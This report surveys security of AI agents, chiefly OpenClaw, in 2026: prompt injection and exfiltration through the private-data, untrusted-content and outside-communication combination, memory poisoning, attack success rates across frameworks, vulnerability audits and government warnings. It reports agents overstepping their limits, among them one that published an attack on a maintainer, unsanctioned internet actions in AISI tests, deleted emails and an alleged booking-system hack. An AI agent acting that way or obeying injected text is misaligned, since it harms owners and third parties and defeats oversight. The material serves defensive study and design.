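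Outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether an agent overreached or followed instructions. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent, which then published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's account, describes the agent as acting autonomously. Its operator later came forward, but the agent's article alone could not show what the operator had told it to do. OpenAI recommends keeping records that link each action to the task and to whoever started it, which would help establish whether an agent had followed instructions.

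*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes "containment failure", in which an agent defeats a security control, from "authority failure", in which it uses access it already has to go beyond its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found examples of authority failure in July 2026, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, and no agent escaped its sandbox.

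Some incidents may involve both kinds of failure. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly also removed someone from the gym's waiting list. If the agent did hack the system, it used access that its owner had no right to grant.

Training can make agents somewhat less likely to use more authority than a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports a study of 400 tasks in which such training reduced this overreach by 6.99 percentage points while preserving the agents' earlier capabilities. Tu and Tu recommend the training as an additional layer, not a replacement for permission checks or sandboxes.

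### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

Willison warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

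An agent's ability to communicate is easy to overlook. If it can load an image from a website or give its owner a link to click, it can put private data in the web address. The invoice assistant could therefore leak an account number through a link in its summary even after the owner withdraws its permission to send mail. Owners can also create the dangerous combination by accident, since MCP makes it easy to connect tools from different sources.

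Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of the following:

- process untrustworthy input
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's warning because it also covers actions such as changing a record, which can do harm without revealing any data.

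Meta uses an email assistant to show how a developer could apply the rule. Each option makes the assistant less useful in a different way:

| What the developer restricts | How the assistant works | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new contacts |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with the real inbox |
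| Outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Fully automatic replies to everyone else |

*OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends the rule to businesses. An OpenClaw agent that reads its owner's mail and otherwise keeps the default settings breaks the rule, because it can read messages from strangers, open private files and run commands without approval.

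The rule is practical because an owner can apply it by listing what the agent can do, without detecting hostile text. But it counts only the abilities used within a session, and memory poisoning works across sessions. An agent that reads no outside content may still start with a note that an attacker planted in an earlier session. An agent with only two of the abilities can also do harm. One that reads strangers' posts and publishes in its owner's name could damage the owner's reputation without access to private data.

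Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve actions without thinking. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Permissions for each task

Per-task permissions give an agent only the access it needs for its current task and remove that access afterwards. The invoice assistant could read mail, invoices and past payments while preparing a summary, but could make payments only when the owner asked it to pay a bill.

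OpenAI recommends temporary credentials for this problem. Starting a task creates a token that can record the task's purpose and limits. The agent's software then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that work only with particular services. This is advice from a company that sells AI agents, not evidence from a test.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that automatically decides which permissions a task needs. Each department has a fixed list of the permissions its agents may ever receive. A small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, and rules forbid certain combinations. The agent gets a permission only if the list, the model and the rules all allow it. The system sets these permissions before the agent starts work, so an email the agent reads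 later cannot add any.

Noyan wrote 600 task descriptions for an invented company, used 500 to train the model and tested it on the other 100. The results gave more weight to permissions that could do more harm. Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, the department lists removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%, and the rules against combinations added no measurable benefit.

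This protection made the agents less useful. In 21% of the tests, the system withheld at least one permission that the task needed, so the task would fail or require a person to grant more access. Noyan had decided beforehand that practical use required a rate below 10%. The 84.4% figure also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tests, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for Noyan's model at comparable settings.

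Per-task permissions can still be too broad. An agent allowed to make payments for one invoice could use that permission to renew the subscription in OpenAI's example. A narrower permission could specify the payee and amount, but someone would have to supply those details for each payment. The system also relies on the task description, so an attacker who can change it may be able to obtain extra permissions.

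### Tracking where data came from

Data-origin tracking labels information with its source, so that software outside the model can restrict how the agent uses it. For example, a rule might stop the agent from using a bank account number from a stranger's email for a payment until the owner confirms it. Pirch and colleagues recommend labelling untrusted data and tracking how the agent processes it.

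These labels are hard to keep accurate once a model has read the data. If the model summarises five emails, the software cannot reliably trace each sentence to the email that influenced it. To be safe, the system could label everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, but then an agent that had read one webpage might need approval for almost every later action.

Ma and colleagues built ZoneClaw to apply this idea to an agent's memory. It keeps the owner's fixed policies, trusted notes and outside claims in separate areas, and records the source of each outside claim. One process reads outside content and saves claims from it, but cannot take external actions. The processes that plan and carry out tasks use only the policies and trusted notes. A gatekeeper, which also relies on a language model, can move a claim into the trusted notes after checking it against information that outsiders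 cannot edit directly.

ZoneClaw reduced the number of successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agents completed the user's task in 458 trials. Most of the attackers' claims remained in memory, but the agents rarely acted on them. The gatekeeper accepted all the harmless facts in a separate set of 30 trials. It also stopped all 30 attacks by simulated attackers who knew the design. These attackers either planted false evidence of approval or split a harmful claim into harmless-looking parts.

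The researchers adapted four other defences to the same attacks. ClawGuard checks actions before they run. MELON repeats the agent's work with the user's request hidden to see whether injected text is driving its actions. PrivSep separates the agent's privileges, and Watcher is a monitor. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each scenario had 30 attacks. The last column covers the 60 email and chat trials, in which an agent could complete the task even if the attack succeeded.

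| Defence | Extra email copies | Extra chat copies | Wrong forum source | Wrong marketplace source | Email and chat tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 28 | 30 | 18 | 59 |
| Watcher | 8 | 26 | 22 | 26 | 56 |
| ClawGuard | 0 | 28 | 29 | 15 | 50 |
| MELON | 18 | 27 | 29 | 23 | 59 |
| PrivSep | 1 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 52 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

The comparison probably favours ZoneClaw, because its designers chose the attacks and adapted the other defences themselves. Passing work between ZoneClaw's processes causes delays, and the agent completed slightly fewer email and chat tasks with ZoneClaw than with no defence. The prototype separates its processes through the agent framework's settings rather than the operating system, so the tests do not show how well it would resist an attack on the framework itself.

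### Separating the parts of an agent

An operating system gives each program its own memory and controls how programs exchange information. Pirch and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for agents. Each tool call or skill would receive only the information it needs, and the runtime would control what information passes from one to the next. The checks would run outside the model.

For example, one part of the invoice assistant could read an email and pass on only the invoice number, amount and due date. Another part could prepare the payment without reading the email. This would keep most hostile instructions away from the part that handles money, although the amount could still be false. The assistant might also miss a useful note in the email, such as one saying that the supplier had already received half the money.

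Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on existing agents, mostly with their recommended default settings. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on Nanobot and IronClaw, although some attacks did not apply to every agent. Five of the attacks were designed to bypass the separation between the agent's tools and protected resources. All five worked on OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default, but only one worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot.

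Separation inside the agents was much weaker, and sandboxes had done little to improve it. All four agents let one user obtain another user's data, and none isolated the results of different tool calls from one another.

PrivSep gives some indication of what more internal separation can achieve. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it stopped nearly all the extra email copies but only a few of the extra chat copies, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues argue that strict isolation also makes it harder for an agent to learn from its surroundings, because useful outside information cannot influence its later work.

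### Monitors that reduce access as risk rises

A monitor checks an agent's behaviour while the agent works. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate "Watcher" agent that receives information about an OpenClaw session and can stop a risky action or require a person to confirm it. Because the Watcher runs outside the agent it supervises, someone who manipulates that agent cannot easily turn the Watcher off. Liu and colleagues rate this as safer than adding safety rules through a skill or plugin, but it needs continuous computing power and is harder to set up.

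In tests by Ma and colleagues, Watcher prevented many of the extra email copies but few of the extra chat copies, and more marketplace attacks succeeded with it than without it. The marketplace result may be partly due to chance, since there were only 30 trials. ClawGuard stopped every extra email copy, but the agent completed only 20 of the 30 email tasks. Memory poisoning is hard for monitors to detect because each action can look normal. For example, nothing about a visit to a marketplace shows that an attacker chose the seller.

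Some systems also change an agent's permissions while it works. For example, a system could raise an agent's risk score after the agent reads an unfamiliar webpage, then withdraw its right to send mail. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, reports that Microsoft is adding controls that grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk rises, though this is a commercial claim about Microsoft's own product. An agent may do harm before its score rises, and it will lose access it needs for legitimate work if the score rises too easily.

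Meta suggests a simpler method that needs no risk score. An agent could start with internet access but no access to internal systems. When it needed those systems, it would lose the ability to communicate externally for the rest of the session. Hostile text from the internet might still influence its work, but the agent could not send internal data out. If the owner wanted to email the results to a customer, a person would have to send them.

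## What vulnerability counts and audits show

An agent can misuse its access even when every control works as designed, but OpenClaw's controls have also had hundreds of flaws. When the developers accept a report of a flaw, they publish a security advisory. Many flaws also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets different databases refer to the same flaw. Published totals for OpenClaw in 2026 range from 401 to 1,309, mainly because people have counted different things.

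### Advisories by component

Suwansathit and colleagues made the most detailed count, collecting 470 advisories dated between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and sorting them by the faulty component and the kind of attack each flaw allowed. For a subset, they compared the code before and after the fix to learn what the developers had assumed.

| Component | Advisories in the February count | Advisories by 15 April | Share in April |
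|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command check | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, which carries out the model's tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway had the most advisories and the most severe ones. Seven were critical and 47 high, together almost 45% of its total. This is worrying because every other component relies on the gateway to decide which connections to trust. The container boundary had far fewer advisories, but two were critical and 14 high.

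In February, the command check had the most advisories, but by April it ranked third, even though researchers had found 31 more flaws in it. Advisories about messaging channels more than tripled over the same period. At least part of this change in ranking probably reflects where researchers were looking.

Only 11 advisories concern the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. The low count doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because OpenClaw's security policy has listed it as out of scope. A successful prompt injection normally leads to an advisory only if it also gets past another control.

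### Why separate checks failed

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that each OpenClaw component applied its own rules about what to trust, and that none checked a request along its whole route. Their main example combines three flaws, each rated moderate or high. Two parts of the software let a tool call choose which gateway to contact, and sent the access token to that gateway. Another part let anyone with the token change the list of approved commands. Someone who could influence the agent's tool calls could therefore run programs on the owner's machine.

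Each of these decisions was reasonable if everyone was honest. For example, a person with the token could already ask the agent to run commands, so letting them edit the approvals may have seemed harmless. The developers fixed the flaws by accepting only gateway addresses that the owner had configured and by blocking changes to approvals through that route.

The sandbox had a similar problem. OpenClaw passed the owner's container settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. The code relied on the assumption that only a trusted person could have written these settings, but a malicious plugin could change them and open the sandbox. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, because the developers had to write the missing check.

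OpenClaw also lets one agent session send messages to another. It used to store these messages as if a user had typed them, so an attacker who manipulated one agent could use it to instruct others. The software now records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or OpenClaw itself. Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling all the text a model reads by its source, and adding a single checkpoint that checks who started a request and what it would do before anything runs.

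Their explanation is convincing for the flaws they examined closely. It is less certain for all 470, because they mostly limited their close reading to the 190 advisories in the February count, and knowing which component contained a flaw does not explain why the developers made the mistake.

### What users and developers report

Advisories mostly leave out problems caused by how people set up the software. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) searches public discussions for these problems. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to screen them for security concerns. Both models flagged 1,218 of the posts, and the researchers read those and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 problem reports with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

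The researchers matched these reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Access problems were the largest group, followed by exposure of private data (18.4%), injection of hostile input (16.7%) and unsafe execution, including malicious skills (11.7%).

One report can contain several instances. One Reddit post, for example, described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and poor record-keeping. Reddit posts averaged two instances each, while GitHub reports averaged about one. People who listed everything wrong with their installation therefore had more influence on the percentages.

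Akhond and colleagues did not test whether the reported weaknesses were real. One user connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The cause could have been a flaw, a setting the user overlooked or a misinterpretation by the model. The researchers therefore treat their data as a record of people's concerns and do not use it to estimate how common each problem is.

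These reports are still useful because they include problems that an advisory would probably miss. One agent kept retrying a failed task overnight and in six hours used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

Reddit users also offered 543 pieces of security advice. The most common was to limit the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating the agent (17%) and monitoring it (14%). One person suggested giving an agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes to code. Akhond and colleagues argue that users give this advice because OpenClaw's built-in protections are missing or weak. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, which fits this explanation, but people also exchange security advice about well-protected software.

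Both studies found many access problems, but their percentages can't be compared because Suwansathit and colleagues sorted flaws by where they occurred, while Akhond and colleagues sorted them by type. The two sets of flaws may also overlap, since a GitHub report can describe a flaw that has its own advisory.

### The Trail of Bits audit

In an audit, one team examines the software and confirms each flaw it finds. OpenClaw had an audit in 2026 through a programme that OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), human experts in the programme check the findings of AI-assisted searches before passing them to a project's developers.

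The audit confirmed 24 flaws, of which none was critical, two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. These figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a post on OpenClaw's blog. According to the summary, versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed every flaw that required action.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging given that the gateway alone had seven critical advisories by April. But an audit can miss flaws, and the auditors may have graded severity differently from the advisories. The public account of the audit also comes from OpenClaw, and the programme's sponsor, OpenAI, employs Steinberger and supports the project.

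The auditors found four recurring faults, which ClawBeat describes only in general terms. Some of the recent flaws in stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw*, a list based on the US National Vulnerability Database, are similar, but the list does not link them to the audit.

Restrictions can be lost when one agent hands work to another. If a colleague may use an agent only to read files, and that agent gives part of the job to a second agent without passing on the restriction, the second may be able to change files. A related flaw in OpenClaw's Google Meet plugin let an agent use one of the plugin's commands to start programs on a connected device without the usual approval.

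Software may identify the same agent by a readable name in one place and an internal number in another. If an owner blocks the name but a component checks only the number, the block has no effect. Developers can prevent this by converting every identifier to one standard form before checking it.

One part of OpenClaw checked that a sandboxed file was in a permitted folder before deleting or renaming it. If another program changed the path just after the check, OpenClaw could delete or rename a file outside the sandbox instead. The developers fixed this in version 2026.7.1. OpenClaw's command check guards against the same kind of fault by confirming that an approved script has not changed.

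**Access after revocation.** On ClawHub, a person who had published a skill for an organisation could still transfer or delete it after the organisation withdrew their rights, because ClawHub checked who had originally published the skill before checking the person's current rights. The developers fixed the public site on 11 September. This kind of fault is more dangerous with agents because a single task can run for hours. If the software checks permissions only at the start, withdrawing access partway through may not stop the agent. OpenClaw concluded from the audit that permissions should be checked again while a task is running.

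These findings support what Suwansathit and colleagues concluded in April, that a component can perform its own check correctly and still allow a harmful action if it receives incomplete information from another component or if circumstances change after the check.

### Why the totals differ

Steinberger published OpenClaw's own figures on the project's blog. They include every report submitted through GitHub's advisory system, even those the developers rejected. stack.watch counts CVE records, including those for related products such as ClawHub. *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* counts CVE records only for the OpenClaw package on npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software.

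| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Reports received, including invalid ones | 10 January to 30 April | 1,309 |
| OpenClaw | Published advisories | 10 January to 30 April | 535 |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Advisories | 31 January to 15 April | 470 |
| stack.watch | CVE records for all OpenClaw products | 2026, to late September | 638 |
| stack.watch | CVE records for the main program | 2026, to late September | 608 |
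| *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* | CVE records for the npm package | 2026 | 401 |

Adding these totals would count many flaws several times. Even a single database can include a flaw twice. The security company Corgea, for example, lists several entries labelled "Duplicate Advisory".

CVE totals can also be too low. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking* reports that OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks. The security company VulnCheck asked to handle the CVE numbers for 170 advisories that had none. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, refused because the procedure was not meant to cover everything from one supplier.

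According to the security company Socket, Josh Bressers of Anchore considered this refusal "overly pedantic", while others questioned whether the flaws needed CVE numbers when the advisories were already public. Companies whose security tools track only CVE numbers could miss a serious flaw that has only a GitHub advisory.

A CVE record can also be dated after the flaw was fixed. stack.watch dates several OpenClaw records to 26 September, although the developers had already fixed those flaws in version 2026.7.1. A rise in CVE records that month therefore does not show that OpenClaw had become less secure.

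### More scrutiny, more flaws

The number of advisories depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist. Researchers filed about four a day in the first half of February, more than 12 a day in the second half, and about five a day from March to mid-April. The spike probably reflects more attention from researchers, since the code is unlikely to have become three times worse and then recovered.

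A single research group can noticeably change the number of advisories a project publishes. AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for flaws, found the flaws behind 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 published advisories, about one in five. If AISLE had chosen another project, OpenClaw's early record might have looked better with the same code.

Even thorough searches can miss flaws. The maintainer of another project told Trail of Bits that its programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had been audited the year before and many people had since searched the code with AI.

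Steinberger says people have an incentive to report flaws in OpenClaw because each CVE is "a career trophy". By 30 April, the developers had closed 746 reports as invalid, or 57% of the total. They published only 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the rejected reports described only an agent's ability to run commands, which is OpenClaw's intended function.

But the developers also decide what counts as a flaw. They consider running commands without approval to be intended behaviour, so a report about this default would not become an advisory. Few advisories could therefore mean that the software is secure, or that the project accepts more risks by design.

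Steinberger's criticism of *Agents of Chaos*, a February study, illustrates the disagreement. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they gave the agents administrator rights, disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. His objection is fair where the researchers weakened the normal settings, but a default installation now also runs without a sandbox and gives agents broad access to commands, so the objection is weaker on those points.

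The reports led to improvements. OpenClaw's developers now run automated security checks before accepting new code, and two people handle each release instead of one. They have also moved features from the main program into plugins, so a flaw in one of them affects fewer people. The Google Meet flaw, for example, affected only owners who had enabled that plugin.

Steinberger says far fewer reports arrived as the developers made the system more secure. Better security may explain part of the drop, but researchers may also have moved on to other projects or stopped sending reports the developers were likely to reject.

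### Flaws and actual harm

An advisory describes what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has done it. For example, the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists an authorisation flaw in OpenClaw that could give an attacker total control but has no known exploitation.

None of the 401 flaws listed in *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* appears in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eleven have a public exploit, meaning a working method of attack. This suggests that most of the flaws have not led to known attacks, but some attacks may have gone unreported, because someone whose home computer is hacked through an agent may never learn how it happened.

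Serious harm can also happen without an advisory. Summer Yue's lost emails, the exposed Moltbook database and the password-stealing skills on ClawHub did not depend on a flaw in OpenClaw, so an owner who installed every security update could still suffer similar harm.

Severity scores have limits too. stack.watch gives OpenClaw's flaws an average of 6.8 out of ten, but each score covers only one flaw. The three flaws that Suwansathit and colleagues combined were much more dangerous together than their individual scores suggested. Also, a severe flaw in a channel adapter poses little danger to an owner who has never turned that channel on.

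Owners benefit more from knowing whether a flaw affects their version and settings, and whether a fix is available, than from knowing the total number of flaws. Akhond and colleagues studied 180 GitHub reports. Developers had closed 137 of them, although closing a report does not always mean they fixed the problem.

### Comparing OpenClaw with other software

OpenClaw's totals look less unusual beside those from other recent searches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in its first week. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects that found an average of about 20 issues in each. Some of these issues led to fixes in OpenSSH, a long-established program for secure remote access.

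The 24 flaws the audit found in OpenClaw are close to that average, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw is as secure as those projects. The searches used different methods, and the projects differ in size and purpose. A flaw in an agent framework may also do more damage than a similar flaw in a program with less access.

Comparing advisory totals for different agent frameworks would be even less reliable. OpenClaw is much better known than its competitors and changes quickly. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that it had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 recorded code changes by 26 August. A smaller framework may have fewer advisories because its code is safer, because it has less code, or because hardly anyone has examined it.

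Running the same tests on each framework avoids much of this problem. Pirch and colleagues tried their 16 attacks on four agents, and only OpenClaw resisted none of them. They tested versions from the spring, but their results are still better evidence than advisory totals are that OpenClaw's default settings gave less protection than its competitors' did.

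## Warnings and restrictions from public authorities

Public authorities began warning people about OpenClaw's default settings in February 2026, less than three months after its first release. Some published technical alerts about flaws or risky settings. Others advised people on how to use the software or told them to keep it away from certain data. China and Hong Kong restricted its use in public bodies. As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have taken enforcement action, such as a formal investigation or a fine, over OpenClaw or a similar open-source agent.

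### China's first alerts

On 5 February, China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), run by the industry ministry, warned that default or improper settings put OpenClaw at higher risk of attacks and data leaks. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the NVDB told owners to check whether outsiders could reach their agent over the internet, review its permissions and credentials, and close unneeded public access. The alert came within days of the jump in exposed control panels recorded by Censys. The NVDB also blamed unclear trust boundaries, a problem that Suwansathit and colleagues later traced through OpenClaw's code.

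China's national cyber emergency response team, CNCERT, issued its own alert on 10 March. By then the big Chinese cloud companies were offering one-click installation of OpenClaw, so people could run it without learning how it worked. CNCERT called the default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026).

According to CGTN, CNCERT described four dangers: prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, malicious skills and known flaws in the software. As an example of a mistake, CNCERT described an agent that misunderstands its owner and deletes emails, which had happened to Summer Yue a few weeks earlier. Updates mainly help with known flaws. For the other dangers, CNCERT recommended running the agent in a container, limiting its permissions, keeping keys out of plain text and recording what the agent does. It told owners to install security patches promptly but to turn off automatic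 updates, apparently for plugins, whose updates could bring in harmful code from a publisher the owner once trusted.

### The "six dos and six don'ts"

The NVDB followed on 11 March with more practical advice, which it had drawn up with agent providers and security companies. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces the full text. The title uses OpenClaw's Chinese nickname, "lobster". In shortened form, the advice is:

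| Subject | Do | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Download the latest stable version from official channels | Use third-party copies or old versions |
| Internet exposure | Check regularly for exposure and take an exposed agent offline | Expose the agent to the internet |
| Permissions | Grant only the rights the task needs | Install it with an administrator account |
| Skills | Read a skill's code before installing it | Use skills that ask for a password, a ZIP download or a script |
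| Deception | Block suspicious scripts, and disconnect the gateway if the agent behaves oddly | Visit unknown websites or read untrusted documents |
| Long-term protection | Look for flaws and repair them | Turn off detailed logs |

In its advice on permissions, the NVDB also asked for a second confirmation or a person's approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. It preferred that the agent run in a container or virtual machine.

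The NVDB adapted this advice to four kinds of use. For offices, it recommended putting agents on a separate part of the network and banning any that the company had not approved. It advised programmers to avoid running agents directly on live systems, and said a personal assistant should have access only to the folders it needed. For financial trading, it warned that a poisoned memory could cause bad trades and that an agent out of control might keep placing orders, so it called for human checks and an emergency stop.

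An owner who followed the NVDB's rule on skills would have refused many of the malicious skills later studied in *MalSkillBench*, because most of them told the owner to install a fake requirement. The rule against untrusted documents is much harder to follow, because reading mail and webpages from strangers is a large part of what people want an agent to do. The NVDB also recommended a list of forbidden commands for programmers. Like OpenClaw's own command check, such a list is weak because it relies on the command's text.

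### Police, industry and cloud providers

On 13 March, a cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that OpenClaw's permission controls could fail during a task, and that the agent might then ignore its user, delete data or take over the device. The centre also said that default settings allowed access from any outside address and that remote access needed no authentication (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

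Neither claim matches OpenClaw's documented defaults for an ordinary installation. The centre may have been referring to older copies, or to ready-made server versions with different settings. Its warning about keys and chat records stored in plain text was more accurate.

A warning to industrial firms, published by Huanqiu, went further and described the weakness in permission control as inherent. If a factory gave OpenClaw high-level rights to help run its machines, the agent could issue wrong instructions, stop a production line or damage equipment. Under the warning, firms should not, as a rule, give OpenClaw system-level rights.

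CNCERT and an industry association, the Cyberspace Security Association of China, published joint guidelines on 22 March. They advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine or container, and not to process sensitive personal data with it. Unlike the earlier alerts, the guidelines also covered cloud providers and developers. Cloud providers were to assess the security of their services and strengthen the basic protection of their servers. Including cloud providers was sensible because they choose the default settings for one-click installations, and changing one setting can protect thousands of customers who never read an alert.

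### Limits on banks, state firms and agencies

The strongest Chinese measures became public through unnamed sources. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. According to the version of the report in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), several organisations had to tell their superiors about existing installations so that these could be checked and possibly removed. Some employees were not allowed to install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.

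heise online's *AI bot hype in China* adds that some of the bans may have extended to the families of military personnel. The German news site also attributes part of the workplace advice to CNCERT. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions a separate warning from the People's Bank of China, the central bank, about AI in the financial sector.

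Reuters could not immediately verify the Bloomberg report (Parashuraman, 2026). Bloomberg's sources described notices of varying strictness, but Tom's Hardware went further, announcing a ban on government computers in its headline. Real restrictions probably existed, because the sources were specific and the notices closely matched the public alerts of the same week. It is much less clear how many organisations had a complete ban and whether the bans lasted.

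For a bank, a ban on running agents on office devices is easier to enforce than advice on permissions. The bank does not have to rely on each employee to configure a sandbox, and an agent that is not on the device cannot inherit the employee's access to customer records. But the ban does not stop someone from connecting an agent at home to a work account unless the bank also controls which devices can log in.

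### Promotion alongside the warnings

Meanwhile, several local governments in China introduced policies that promoted OpenClaw while regulating it, according to Conventus Law's *The Criminal Law Risks of Raising Crayfish*. "Raising crayfish" is slang for running an OpenClaw agent.

The warnings coincided with new OpenClaw products and promotions. According to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), Tencent launched a set of OpenClaw products on 10 March, the day of CNCERT's alert. On 11 March, when the NVDB published its dos and don'ts, the National Supercomputing Internet, a national computing platform, offered each user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw. Huawei's Kevin Ho posted the same day that he was testing a phone assistant built on it.

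A government can keep a risky program out of its banks and ministries and still want local companies to build products with it, so these policies conflict less than they seem to. In the alerts, authorities mostly explained how to use OpenClaw more safely and did not tell the public to stop using it. But a newcomer who accepted the free tokens that week would have had a strong reason to install the software at once and little reason to read the NVDB's instructions first.

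### From alerts to general rules

China followed its warnings about one program with draft guidance on agents more generally. On 31 March, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards body, published a draft guide to installing, configuring, using and removing agents like OpenClaw. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that the draft applied to open-source agents and excluded commercial systems. The draft also covered "shadow agents", which employees run without their company's approval.

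The draft recommended that individuals run OpenClaw in a protected cloud environment, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026). This keeps the agent away from files on the owner's computer. However, many of the control panels found online in February were on rented cloud servers, so the safety of this setup depends heavily on the provider's protection.

TC260 released the final version on 1 July, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The guideline's title now refers to intelligent agents and no longer mentions OpenClaw. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) says agents must pass a security assessment before use. This requirement is weaker than a legal licensing requirement because the guideline is a practice guide to help people comply with existing laws.

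It was one of several steps that summer. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists three regulatory developments in July, on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI, and sees in them a shift from broad principles to detailed rules. According to Reed Smith's *Hong Kong's new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy*, by late August China's framework was moving towards mandatory filing and registration, and a draft AI law was before the national legislature.

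### The Dutch warning

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published its warning to individual users and organisations on 12 February, a week after the first Chinese alert. The AP said OpenClaw and similar experimental systems might not meet basic security requirements, and advised against using them on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, an opinion article, summarises the warning.

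The AP enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and reminded organisations that it could intervene. Under the GDPR, an authority can order an organisation to stop processing personal data, carry out an unannounced inspection or impose a fine. These powers gave the Dutch warning more weight than its wording suggests. A firm that gave an OpenClaw agent access to customer records after 12 February would find it hard to argue that it had not been warned.

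A Dutch parliamentary paper hosted by 1848 soon cited the warning by its official title, "AP warns of major security risks with AI agents such as OpenClaw" (translated from Dutch). According to the paper, attackers may take over accounts or obtain private data when an assistant has broad access to many apps and sources of information. It may also become unclear who is responsible for what the assistant does, a problem the technical alerts mostly leave out.

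### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), issued an alert on 16 March. The PCPD (2026) explained that agents generally have more access by default than chatbots, including to files, emails, stored passwords and browser contents. Without strict limits, an agent could expose a great deal of personal data, some of it belonging to people other than the user. The PCPD also warned that an agent might misread a request and delete all of a user's email.

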